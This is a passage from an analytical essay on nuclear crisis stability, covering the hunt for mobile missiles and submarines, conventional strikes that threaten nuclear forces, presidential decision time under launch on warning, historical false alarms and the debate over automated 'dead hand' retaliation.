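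Radio signals can also reveal a launcher's location. Long and Green describe in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* how the Soviet SS-25 missile travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, all of which might communicate by radio. Satellites could probably locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. An eavesdropper who could decode the messages might locate it more precisely by learning over months which code name referred to which forest clearing.

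In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target Soviet mobile missiles. According to the National Security Agency's own history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of them. Long and Green think the programme had some success, but their evidence is indirect because most of the record is still secret. Even if the programme had met its goal, a quarter to a half of the missiles could have survived. Success on that scale might have reduced the damage in a nuclear war that had already begun, but it would not have been a good reason to start one.

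A country with only a few launchers has more to fear from fast conventional strikes. The Pentagon has paid for secret research on using AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, according to DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*. Such software could save analysts a lot of time searching images, but no public results show how often it finds a real launcher.

### Hitting the launcher before it moves

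The table shows roughly how many weapons an attacker needs to cover everywhere a launcher could be if it drives away at 40 km/h as soon as the sensors lose it. A conventional missile can destroy the launcher by exploding within 100 metres of it, and a nuclear warhead by exploding within three kilometres. The table ignores overlap between blast areas, so the true numbers for open ground would be higher.

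| Time from last sighting to impact | Conventional missiles, open ground | Conventional missiles, one road | Nuclear warheads, open ground | Nuclear warheads, one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1,600 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 40,000 | 200 | 45 | 7 |

The attacker gains a lot if the launcher has to stay on a road. The SS-25 weighed more than 100 tonnes with its vehicle, so it could use only certain roads. But an attacker that loses track of the launcher can't make up for it by firing more conventional missiles, as it could with nuclear ones. Something has to track the launcher until impact and correct the missile's aim, as Assault Breaker was supposed to do with tanks. A drone overhead could do this if it could stay there despite the enemy's air defences.

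The hunt for Iraq's Scuds in 1991 is the usual evidence that mobile missiles are difficult to destroy. American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against the mobile launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green think the comparison is misleading. American intelligence hadn't mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, and Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, so there was little to intercept. The Scud also weighed less than half as much as an SS-25.

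Those are good objections, but the further argument that nuclear missiles would have tolerated much larger errors in location doesn't help the case for a conventional attack. A conventional hunt for nuclear launchers would face the same problem as the Scud hunt, although with much better sensors and software.

Faster targeting makes little difference against missile silos, which don't move, and accuracy matters far more. Press calculates that two American nuclear warheads delivered by Minuteman missiles had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance now. He expects that conventional weapons will soon be able to carry out most of such an attack, but a conventional warhead would have to hit the silo almost exactly.

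### What the defender can do

The defender only needs to make the attacker unsure, which it can do without defeating every sensor. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile hidden in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran point out that even with the best satellite pictures, an attacker couldn't have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. A defender can also jam radars, or set up hundreds of cheap transmitters to imitate each real one.

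The attacker can't easily test its software against these tricks, because a careful defender won't show all of them in peacetime. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also concluded that fairly simple countermeasures might have defeated the space radar the United States was planning, but that China still couldn't be certain its DF-31 missiles would survive because the American arsenal was so large.

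This uncertainty should discourage a deliberate first strike, but it may not reassure the defender. If China thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States can find all its launchers, it may send them out of their garages early in a crisis. Satellites that can't follow launchers through a forest may still detect crews preparing to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an enemy who believed war was imminent might then attack before the launchers got away.

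### Why submarines are harder to find

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so an attacker mostly has to listen for submarines. Fetter and Sankaran say that a fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves.

A navy that loses contact with a submarine also has to search a much larger area than an army does. After a day at 5 knots, the submarine could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres of open ocean, an area bigger than England, so cutting ten minutes from the kill chain makes no difference to the search.

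Navies have still managed to track missile submarines. From the late 1960s the US Navy used underwater microphones to detect Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the submarines they were following. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles, so its newer submarines could stay near home, where its navy could protect them.

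AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that sensors placed at narrow passages could give early warning of submarines passing through. But Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie Endowment fellow, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and that navies could use decoys that play recordings of submarines. He added that a single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

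A conventional missile can hit a submarine in port because it stays still there. A country that keeps most of its submarines in port may have to send them to sea in a crisis, which could alarm its opponent as much as dispersing launchers would.

### Attacks on shared radars and command posts

The political scientist Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* made the classic argument that a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union could damage Soviet nuclear forces without NATO intending it. NATO aircraft would attack Soviet air defences to reach their targets, but this would open gaps that nuclear bombers could also use. NATO navies hunting submarines that threatened their convoys might also sink submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders would see that they were losing nuclear forces and warning radars, and might not believe that this was a side effect.

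James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment extended the argument to equipment far from the battlefield. An American early-warning satellite, for instance, can detect a nuclear missile launched at Chicago and also helps defend American bases against conventional missiles. China or Russia might disable it so that their conventional missiles get through. The United States could then misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike, an error that Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* calls "misinterpreted warning".

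The same attack could create what Acton calls a "damage-limitation window". Suppose a government plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war by destroying some enemy missiles and intercepting the rest. If it is losing the sensors it needs for this, it may fear that the plan will stop working within days. It might then act sooner, even if it is confident that its own nuclear forces would survive an attack.

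Caitlin Talmadge applied this reasoning to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). An American air campaign in a war over Taiwan would probably attack Chinese missile bases, air defences, submarines and command posts, some of which also serve China's nuclear forces. Talmadge thought the campaign would seriously threaten the arsenal but wouldn't destroy all of it. She gave more weight to what Chinese leaders would conclude about American aims. They might tolerate losing some nuclear launchers if they thought Washington wanted only to stop an invasion, but the same losses would be much more alarming if they thought it wanted to disarm China or overthrow the government.

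A fast kill chain makes this worse by leaving less time for explanations. If strikes were spread over three weeks, the US government could tell Beijing that it was avoiding nuclear missiles and show it by leaving them alone. If US forces hit hundreds of missile sites on the first night, Chinese leaders would have to judge American aims from the damage. Their communications might also be failing, since an attack on a shared command post cuts off the people who could report which launchers had survived.

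It's hard to know how much Russian and Chinese leaders worry about this. Until Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues contributed Russian and Chinese views to a Carnegie report, nearly everyone in the public debate was American. Analysts outside government can only explain how leaders might misread an attack, without knowing how they actually would.

Countries have attacked early-warning radars without provoking a nuclear response. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian one at Armavir in May 2024. In 2026 Iran hit an American one in Qatar, which The Aviationist (2026) describes as part of the missile warning network for the Gulf. Satellite pictures showed damage to at least one of the radar's three faces, according to The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. But neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so Moscow and Washington had little reason to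 expect a nuclear attack to follow. If China disabled the same kind of radar, Washington couldn't dismiss that possibility so easily.

Technology can also reduce this danger. The United States has depended on a few large satellites to warn of attacks and communicate with its nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran argue that hundreds of small satellites would be much harder to disable. Shooting down five would do little damage, so the United States would have less reason to treat the attack as the start of something larger.

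### The BrahMos at Nur Khan

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India attacked 11 Pakistani military sites, including Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, at which it fired BrahMos cruise missiles. The base is close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

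Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025). *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls this figure unverified. Sanaullah is a politician, and Pakistan benefits if other countries think Indian strikes could start a nuclear war.

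His figure is physically plausible. A BrahMos flies at about Mach 2.8, or roughly 950 metres a second near the ground, so it covers 28 to 43 kilometres in that time. A ground radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon, at about that distance. An airborne radar could have given more warning.

Experts disagree about whether the BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. The US Air Force's intelligence centre listed it as conventional in 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. *Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani institute CISS, argues that the missile's payload is large enough for a small nuclear warhead and that some of the aircraft that carry it have a nuclear role. Crisis stability depends more on what Pakistani officers believe in those 30 seconds than on which side is right.

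However, Pakistan didn't have to decide on a nuclear reply within 30 seconds. Its warheads are spread over many sites, so one missile couldn't have destroyed them all. Officers could wait for the impact, learn for certain whether the warhead was nuclear, and still have most of their weapons. The short window would be far more dangerous if dozens of missiles were heading for nuclear storage sites and command posts at once. A government in that position might consider launch on warning.

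Neither India nor Pakistan announced a higher nuclear alert, and there is no public evidence that either moved warheads to its launchers. On 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no meeting had taken place or been scheduled. The military's announcement was probably a signal to India and the United States. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

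Pakistan had also held back in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into its territory, but that was in peacetime and the missile killed nobody. On 10 May 2025, it would have been much harder to recognise such a launch as an accident.

### Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear missiles but which Russia was using to fire conventional ones at Ukraine. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the attack hit about 20 and destroyed about ten.

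Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on important facilities if losing them would disrupt its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones against Ukrainian cities. It moved some bombers to more distant bases but didn't announce a higher nuclear alert, and outside observers reported no sign of one. Ukraine has no nuclear forces to put on alert.

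This case provides little evidence about fast targeting, because Ukraine spent about 18 months planning the attack and the bombers were parked in the open. It is a better test of whether a nuclear power will use nuclear weapons when it loses part of its nuclear force to a conventional attack. It was still a mild test, because Russia kept its submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of its long-range warheads, and could easily understand why Ukraine wanted to destroy those particular aircraft.

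Two crises without nuclear use don't show that the risk is low. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear use, there would be an 81% chance that neither did. In ten such crises, the chance of at least one nuclear use would be 65%. The two outcomes are also weak evidence about a war between the United States and China, in which each side could do much more damage to the other's nuclear forces and would have less practice at interpreting the other's behaviour.

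### Why leaders may still wait

Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the idea that a government would fire its nuclear weapons because it might otherwise lose them. They note that states have often used weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war. Russia, for instance, has fired hundreds of nuclear-capable Iskander missiles at Ukraine. But most attacks with such weapons were on countries without nuclear weapons, so they don't show how a nuclear-armed defender would respond.

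The point about incentives is more convincing. A government with 100 nuclear warheads might be losing ten a day to conventional strikes. Firing the rest at a stronger nuclear power could be much worse than losing them, because the government would probably be destroyed in return. If it waits, it will still have 90 warheads the next day that the enemy has to worry about, and it can use the time to negotiate or hide its launchers.

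The government could instead send its launchers into the countryside with their warheads, let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or explode a single warhead over the sea as a warning. Each step might seem sensible to leaders who want to avoid a full nuclear war, but each gives the enemy more reason to attack and creates more chances for a mistake. Conventional strikes are therefore more likely to lead to nuclear war through a series of such steps than through a sudden decision to use every weapon before it is lost.

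## Does launch on warning leave leaders time to decide?

A US president who wanted to fire America's land-based nuclear missiles before Russian warheads destroyed them would have two to twelve minutes to decide, depending on the estimate. If the attack came from submarines near the coast, the president might have no time. Launch on warning appeals most to a government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack, and fast conventional strikes can give it more reason for doubt.

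### From the first detection to the last missile

The most detailed public timeline is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former launch officer for silo-based Minuteman missiles. The middle column of the table follows that timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. The last column is a rough calculation for submarine-launched missiles that would arrive in 15 minutes. It uses the shortest step times from Blair and from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of how American presidents order nuclear strikes.

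| Step | Land-based attack, minutes after launch | Submarine attack, minutes after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning crews report how confident they are | by 4 | by 4 |
| Officers contact the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4 |
| A general briefs the president | 9–10 | 4–5 |
| **The president deliberates** | **10–17** | **5–6.5** |
| The president gives the order and proves his identity | 17–17.5 | 6.5–7 |
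| The Pentagon sends the order | 18–20 | 7–8 |
| Launch crews check it and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 8–10 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 10–15 |
| Enemy warheads begin to land | 27–30 | 15 |

Satellites can detect a missile only during the four to seven minutes its engines burn. Ground radars detect it later, in mid-flight, between minutes 10 and 15 of Blair's timeline. A president who decides straight away would be relying on satellites alone, while one who waits for the radars might have only two minutes left to choose a response.

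Other estimates differ partly because they count from different points. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best, because confirming the attack uses up so much of the half hour. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of less than ten minutes from the first notification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes a figure of "at most twelve minutes". Blair's timeline alone could produce nearly the whole range, because it gives the president up to 13 minutes counting from the earliest possible phone call and two counting from when the radars finish confirming the attack.

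Launch on warning leaves almost no room for delay. The last Minuteman leaves its silo at minute 27, just as the first warheads may be landing, so a president who took five extra minutes could lose many of the missiles he was trying to save. But American submarines don't start firing until minute 35 in Blair's timeline, and bombers based in the United States take at least eight hours. The time pressure applies only to the silo missiles and to the people and communications needed to order any launch.

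In the submarine case, the president has 90 seconds to decide. If the flight took ten minutes instead of 15, the other steps alone would take longer than the flight, so some Minuteman missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads arrived, even if he approved the launch instantly. A 1981 Pentagon study allowed only three and a half minutes between the first Soviet missile leaving the water and attacks on American command posts, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets government records declassified. The study found no combination of systems and procedures that was fast enough. The Reagan administration then tried to improve the command system, so that finding may no longer hold.

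An attacker would probably strike Washington and the command posts first with submarine-launched missiles, and land-based missiles would reach the silos later. The president would then have to decide before the strike on Washington could kill him. The United States has airborne command posts that can send launch orders if the ones on the ground are destroyed, but their crews still need an order from the president or a successor.

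### American, Russian and Chinese practice

A country can have the ability and a plan to launch on warning without having decided to do so. The United States has had such a plan since October 1979, when a launch-under-attack option for Minuteman missiles entered its nuclear war plan. In the 1980s planners added bombers and submarines. In his directive on nuclear planning, President Reagan told the military not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but to leave Soviet planners very unsure what the United States would do.

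The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) set out a similar policy. The United States keeps the ability to launch while under attack but "does not depend on" it to retaliate, and the military is supposed to look for ways to reduce the pressure to launch early. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the president may also "ride out" an attack and respond later. The 2024 report may already be out of date, because the Arms Control Association published *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* in August 2026.

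Critics doubt that the official wording describes what would happen. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a young officer in the early 1970s, years before the option entered the war plan. American land-based missiles are still on alert every day. If a president had a few minutes to act, everyone on the call might well have rehearsed a prompt launch far more often than a delayed one.

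Russia comes closer to having a declared policy. In October 2018 President Vladimir Putin made remarks that the National Security Archive reads as strongly suggesting a posture of striking back on warning. The doctrine Russia published in November 2024 lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia as one condition that could justify using nuclear weapons. The doctrine therefore permits launch on warning but doesn't require it.

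Specialists disagree even about whether the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. American intelligence reported in the 1970s that as much as 70% of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Blair concluded that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans as the warning system improved. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, argued in 2019 that the Soviet Union never had a launch-on-warning posture. The intelligence report is consistent with both views, because missiles that can launch in three minutes could be used either on warning or after the first explosions.

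China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most warheads apart from their missiles, so it could hardly have launched on warning. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it now has about 600 warheads. It has also built hundreds of missile silos and is trying to make its forces quicker to launch, according to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*. The Pentagon says China is developing an "early-warning counterstrike," which would amount to launch on warning, but the Chinese government hasn't announced such a policy. The new silos don't show whether China plans to launch on warning, because an enemy would have to use warheads on them either way.

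### The case for keeping the option

Silos don't move, so an enemy with enough accurate warheads can plan to destroy most of them. Under launch on warning, the missiles would leave before the warheads arrived, and the warheads would hit empty silos. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, wrote around 1970 that being able to launch on warning would make a Soviet attack on US Minuteman missiles "relatively risky and unattractive".

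The option to launch on warning can deter an attack even if the other side thinks the president probably wouldn't use it. Suppose an attack would destroy 90% of 400 silo missiles if the United States waited, leaving 40. If the attacker thinks there is a 30% chance that all 400 will launch first, it has to expect an average of 148 missiles in return. A government planning a disarming strike would have to take that into account, so ambiguity provides much of the benefit without committing the president to launch on warning. At a White House meeting in 1975, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was no disadvantage if the United States appeared irrational to the Soviets on this point.

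Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered. They recommended keeping the ability to use nuclear weapons promptly, because giving it up would remove an option in an extreme emergency and let adversaries know it was gone. They also accepted that hurried decisions make miscalculation more likely. For large attacks, they thought the best remedy was to make sure that US forces and communications would survive.

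Their argument is weaker for launch on warning than for prompt nuclear use in general. They thought the most likely reason for prompt use was an enemy's nuclear strike in a regional war, where the president would have hours or days to decide. The case for firing within minutes depends on an attack big enough to destroy the silos or the command system. By their own account, the United States has a highly survivable nuclear force and is unlikely to face pressure to fire that quickly.

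### How much the president actually chooses

An officer approving a strike in a conventional war needs time, independent information, some knowledge of how the system fails, and freedom to refuse. A president deciding whether to launch on warning is legally completely free to refuse, since nobody else can order the launch and nobody can force him to. He may have less of the other three than the officer does.

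The president hears a summary from a general rather than seeing raw sensor data. The general also presents the options and recommends one. Planners prepared those options long before, in a book that a military aide carries near the president. After Carter complained that the book was too complicated, planners simplified it so much that a former aide likened it to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Planners can draw up a small new strike fairly quickly in a crisis, but not a large one. Advisers may not get on the line in time, and in Blair's account, those who join stay silent unless the president asks for their views.

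Once the president gives the order, hardly anyone can stop it. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so six officers could refuse without preventing a launch. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. Orders can also go out by mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

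Officials made many of these objections when the option was new. A Pentagon study for Carter's defence secretary in 1978 pointed out that the president and every possible successor would have to understand the warning systems thoroughly. It added that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". In 1979 William Odom, a White House adviser, argued that the warning systems weren't good enough, and that the American missiles would mostly hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions could also destroy the American warheads that followed.

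The Carnegie Endowment (2019) says a hurried president might respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. The second risk gets less attention, but it weakens the claim that launch on warning makes retaliation certain. A president who doesn't trust the warning may do nothing until he loses contact with his forces.

Submarines make it much less necessary to rush. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president could decide to delay, because submarines might survive an attack on American territory and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis. Launch on warning would then save only part of a force that could already do enormous damage, and it would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake.

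### What an alarm is worth

How much a leader should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99\,p}{0.99\,p + 0.001\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a million such days, the sensor would give about 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm means roughly a 0.1% chance of attack. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a thousand. Over a million of those days, the same sensor would give 990 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm would mean about a 50% chance of attack.

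A second sensor helps a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. The US warning system uses both satellites that detect heat and radars that detect the missile itself because they rely on different physics. The table assumes that the second sensor is as good as the first. In the third row, a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from faults that set off both.

| What the sensors report | Ordinary day | Severe crisis |
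|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no second sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 49% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, some shared faults | 1% | 91% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.001% | 1% |

The last row shows that in a crisis, the chance of a real attack would fall from 50% to about 1% if the radars detected nothing. A president who decides at minute 10, without waiting for the radars, gives up that check to gain a few minutes.

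The third row is probably closer to reality than the second. Analysts at the aircraft and missile company McDonnell Douglas once called the chance of two different warning systems giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal". That may be true of the sensors, but reports from both systems pass through computers and communication links, where a single failure can affect both.

A conventional war would also make false alarms more common, because hundreds of non-nuclear missiles would be in the air and some sensors would be damaged or jammed. If the false alarm rate rose tenfold, a single alarm would mean only a 9% chance of attack. Leaders at war would be more inclined to believe an alarm, even though the sensors would have become less reliable.

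### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, weeks after Odom had complained about the warning systems, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had let data from a simulated attack into the live warning computer. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about ten minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing.

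In the next false alarm, on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the missile counts kept changing and differed between command posts, and again the sensors had detected no launch, so officers dismissed the warning within minutes. The false alarm recurred three days later. Engineers traced the problem to a faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, that was inserting 2s in place of zeros.

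Both American alarms came from shared equipment that handled the sensors' reports, so a second sensor feeding the same screen wouldn't have helped. Asking the sensor crews directly did help. Neither alarm reached the final conference, which brings in the president. In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken in the night and was about to call the president when he learned that the attack wasn't real. The story fits the June 1980 alarm, which came before dawn, better than the 1979 alarm, which came in mid-morning in Washington, though writers usually link it to 1979.

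On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for a missile launch, and the warning system then reported four more. Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He distrusted the new system and thought an American surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Ground radars later confirmed that nothing was coming.

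*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Michael Horowitz, says that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That is possible, especially as the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations with the United States were terrible. But several people would have had to make further mistakes. Petrov's superiors could have waited for radar confirmation, and they probably would have if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture. Petrov removed one serious risk, but nobody can say how likely those further mistakes were.

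In the last case the sensor detected a real rocket. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and it looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message hadn't reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket flew for about 24 minutes, and the Russians could tell before the flight ended that it was heading away from them.

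It seems exaggerated to call this the closest the world has come to an accidental nuclear war, as some accounts do. The briefcase was probably activated, but it is meant for such alerts, and there is no public evidence that Yeltsin considered firing. The crews had good reason to report a lone missile, because it could have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. But relations with Washington were fairly good, and no larger attack appeared.

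As far as the public record shows, no leader came near to ordering a launch in any of these four cases. In three of them, people found a second source of information within minutes, and Petrov relied on his judgement until one became available. But all four happened in peacetime, when officers could reasonably assume that an attack was unlikely, so they are much weaker evidence of how people would respond to an alarm a few days into a war over Taiwan.

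### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

A government that can't decide fast enough could arrange for retaliation to go ahead without it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s. By most accounts, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* summarises them, the system would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to Soviet forces.

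Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The most important dispute is over whether a person had to make the final decision to launch. Some accounts say the system could complete a launch by itself. Others say leaders had to switch it on during a crisis, and officers in a deep bunker made the final decision after sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow had been lost. Interviews with former Soviet officials after the Cold War didn't settle this.

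Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that it made an accidental war less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, because they knew that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if they were killed. This is a good argument if Perimeter needed real explosions before it would act, because sunlight on clouds or a Norwegian research rocket wouldn't have triggered it. But the argument also depends on Soviet missiles surviving the attack, and Perimeter couldn't deter the United States as long as it was secret.

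In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider something similar. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. They considered other remedies, such as a stronger second-strike force, better advance warning, and placing American weapons close enough to give opponents the same problem. They suggested an AI system, with predetermined responses, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

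Their diagnosis is partly right. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected. But an automated system cannot respond to an attack that its sensors miss. If it waits for explosions instead, the attacked country's own submarines could retaliate without it.

The proposal had many critics. General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said soon afterwards that he strongly favoured using AI in the military, but not in nuclear command and control. In a 2020 article for the Arms Control Association, Michael Klare warned against trusting computers with nuclear decisions because they could misread events and escalate a crisis. Training AI for early warning is also a problem, according to Horowitz's paper, because engineers have no large set of data from real nuclear attacks and would have to use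 simulations.

A predetermined response would also need an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. Petrov made this estimate himself when he asked whether anyone would start a war with five missiles. A programmer would have to set the estimate years in advance, or let the software revise it from political news and troop movements, which could be misleading. The Pentagon's 2024 policy rules out such a system by requiring a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decision, and governments have begun to discuss similar promises to each other.

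### When a fast conventional war raises the pressure

Horowitz argues that fear of a fast conventional defeat could lead governments to launch on warning or to delegate launch authority. This argument applies mainly to states that doubt their second-strike forces. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate than the United States.

Launch on warning gains more for a vulnerable state. Suppose that firing on a false alarm costs a government 100, while waiting through a real attack costs it an extra *w* because it loses weapons. Launching is better only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

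$$\frac{100}{100+w}$$

For a country with missiles safe at sea, *w* might be 5, and the country should wait unless it is more than 95% sure. The threshold falls to 50% if *w* is 100, as it might be for a country that could lose its whole arsenal. In the earlier example, a single alarm in a severe crisis justifies about that much confidence. A conventional war can therefore increase the danger in two ways, by making an alarm more believable and by destroying launchers the government was counting on.

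Launch on warning becomes attractive when conventional strikes threaten a country's nuclear missiles or command system, not merely when the country is losing a conventional war quickly. If its army collapses in three days while its missiles remain safe, its leaders may consider using nuclear weapons first, but they gain nothing by firing within minutes of a radar report. If they mainly fear being killed or cut off, giving commanders the authority to launch is a more natural remedy.

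North Korea is the best real example of the response Horowitz expects from a weak nuclear state facing fast conventional weapons. South Korea has built a conventional system called Kill Chain to destroy the North's missiles before they launch, and it also has plans to strike the North's leadership. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law under which its forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack, nuclear or not, endangers their command system. Outsiders don't know whether North Korea has made any technical arrangements to carry out the law, and the threat may be mostly a bluff to protect Kim Jong Un.

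Second-strike confidence explains the choices of the United States and China less well. The United States has long trusted its submarines to survive an attack, yet it has kept a launch-under-attack option for 47 years. George W. Bush criticised the alert posture as a candidate and Barack Obama wanted to reduce the role of launch under attack, but neither changed the posture. China kept its arsenal off alert for decades when it was small and vulnerable, and seems to be moving towards launch on warning now that the arsenal is larger and harder to destroy. This may be partly because China couldn't have launched on warning before it had good warning satellites, and because it fears newer American weapons more than the old ones. Even so, second-strike confidence clearly isn't the only influence on these choices.

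Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war may be going badly, so a fast defeat wouldn't be a complete surprise. Software that detects launches sooner could also give leaders more time, but only if they trust it the right amount. He expects people to trust new AI systems too much at first, then too little after some accidents, and only later about as much as they deserve. A leader with too much trust might fire on a false alarm, while one with too little might ignore a correct message that the alarm was false.

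Confidence in second-strike forces should still reduce the danger, because a president who can safely wait doesn't have to judge a warning correctly within seven minutes. But that confidence has to last through a conventional war. A government that is sure of its submarines in peacetime may be much less sure after losing contact with two of them in a week.

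## What could give leaders more time?

A government can gain time by extending a deadline or removing it. A better radar might add three minutes to the seven a president has to decide whether to launch missiles. A president whose forces will survive the attack can wait for days. Some steps help the government that takes them whatever its opponent does, while others work only if both sides take them, in which case each side will want to check that the other has.

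### Forces that can wait

Missile submarines at sea give a government the best reason to wait, because they can survive a first strike. The opponent can watch them being built, so no inspections are needed. The main drawback is the expense. Some of the money has to go to spare command posts and radio links, because a surviving submarine is useless if nobody can send it an order.

Submarines that patrol near the other side's coast also leave its leaders less time to decide. In the earlier timeline for a submarine attack, a missile that took 15 minutes to arrive left the president 90 seconds to decide. If the submarines stayed far enough away that the flight took 25 minutes, he would have eleven and a half minutes. Analysts proposed stand-off zones to keep submarines at such distances during the Cold War. But to enforce one, each navy would have to be able to find the other's submarines, at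 least near its own coast, and that ability threatens the submarines that are supposed to make it safe for leaders to wait.

### Dropping launch on warning

A government with survivable forces could also tell its planners to stop preparing to launch on warning. The president could still retaliate, but only after explosions had confirmed the attack, so a false alarm from a faulty chip or a research rocket couldn't start a war. This would make the country safer even if the opponent never believed the policy had changed, so verification hardly matters.

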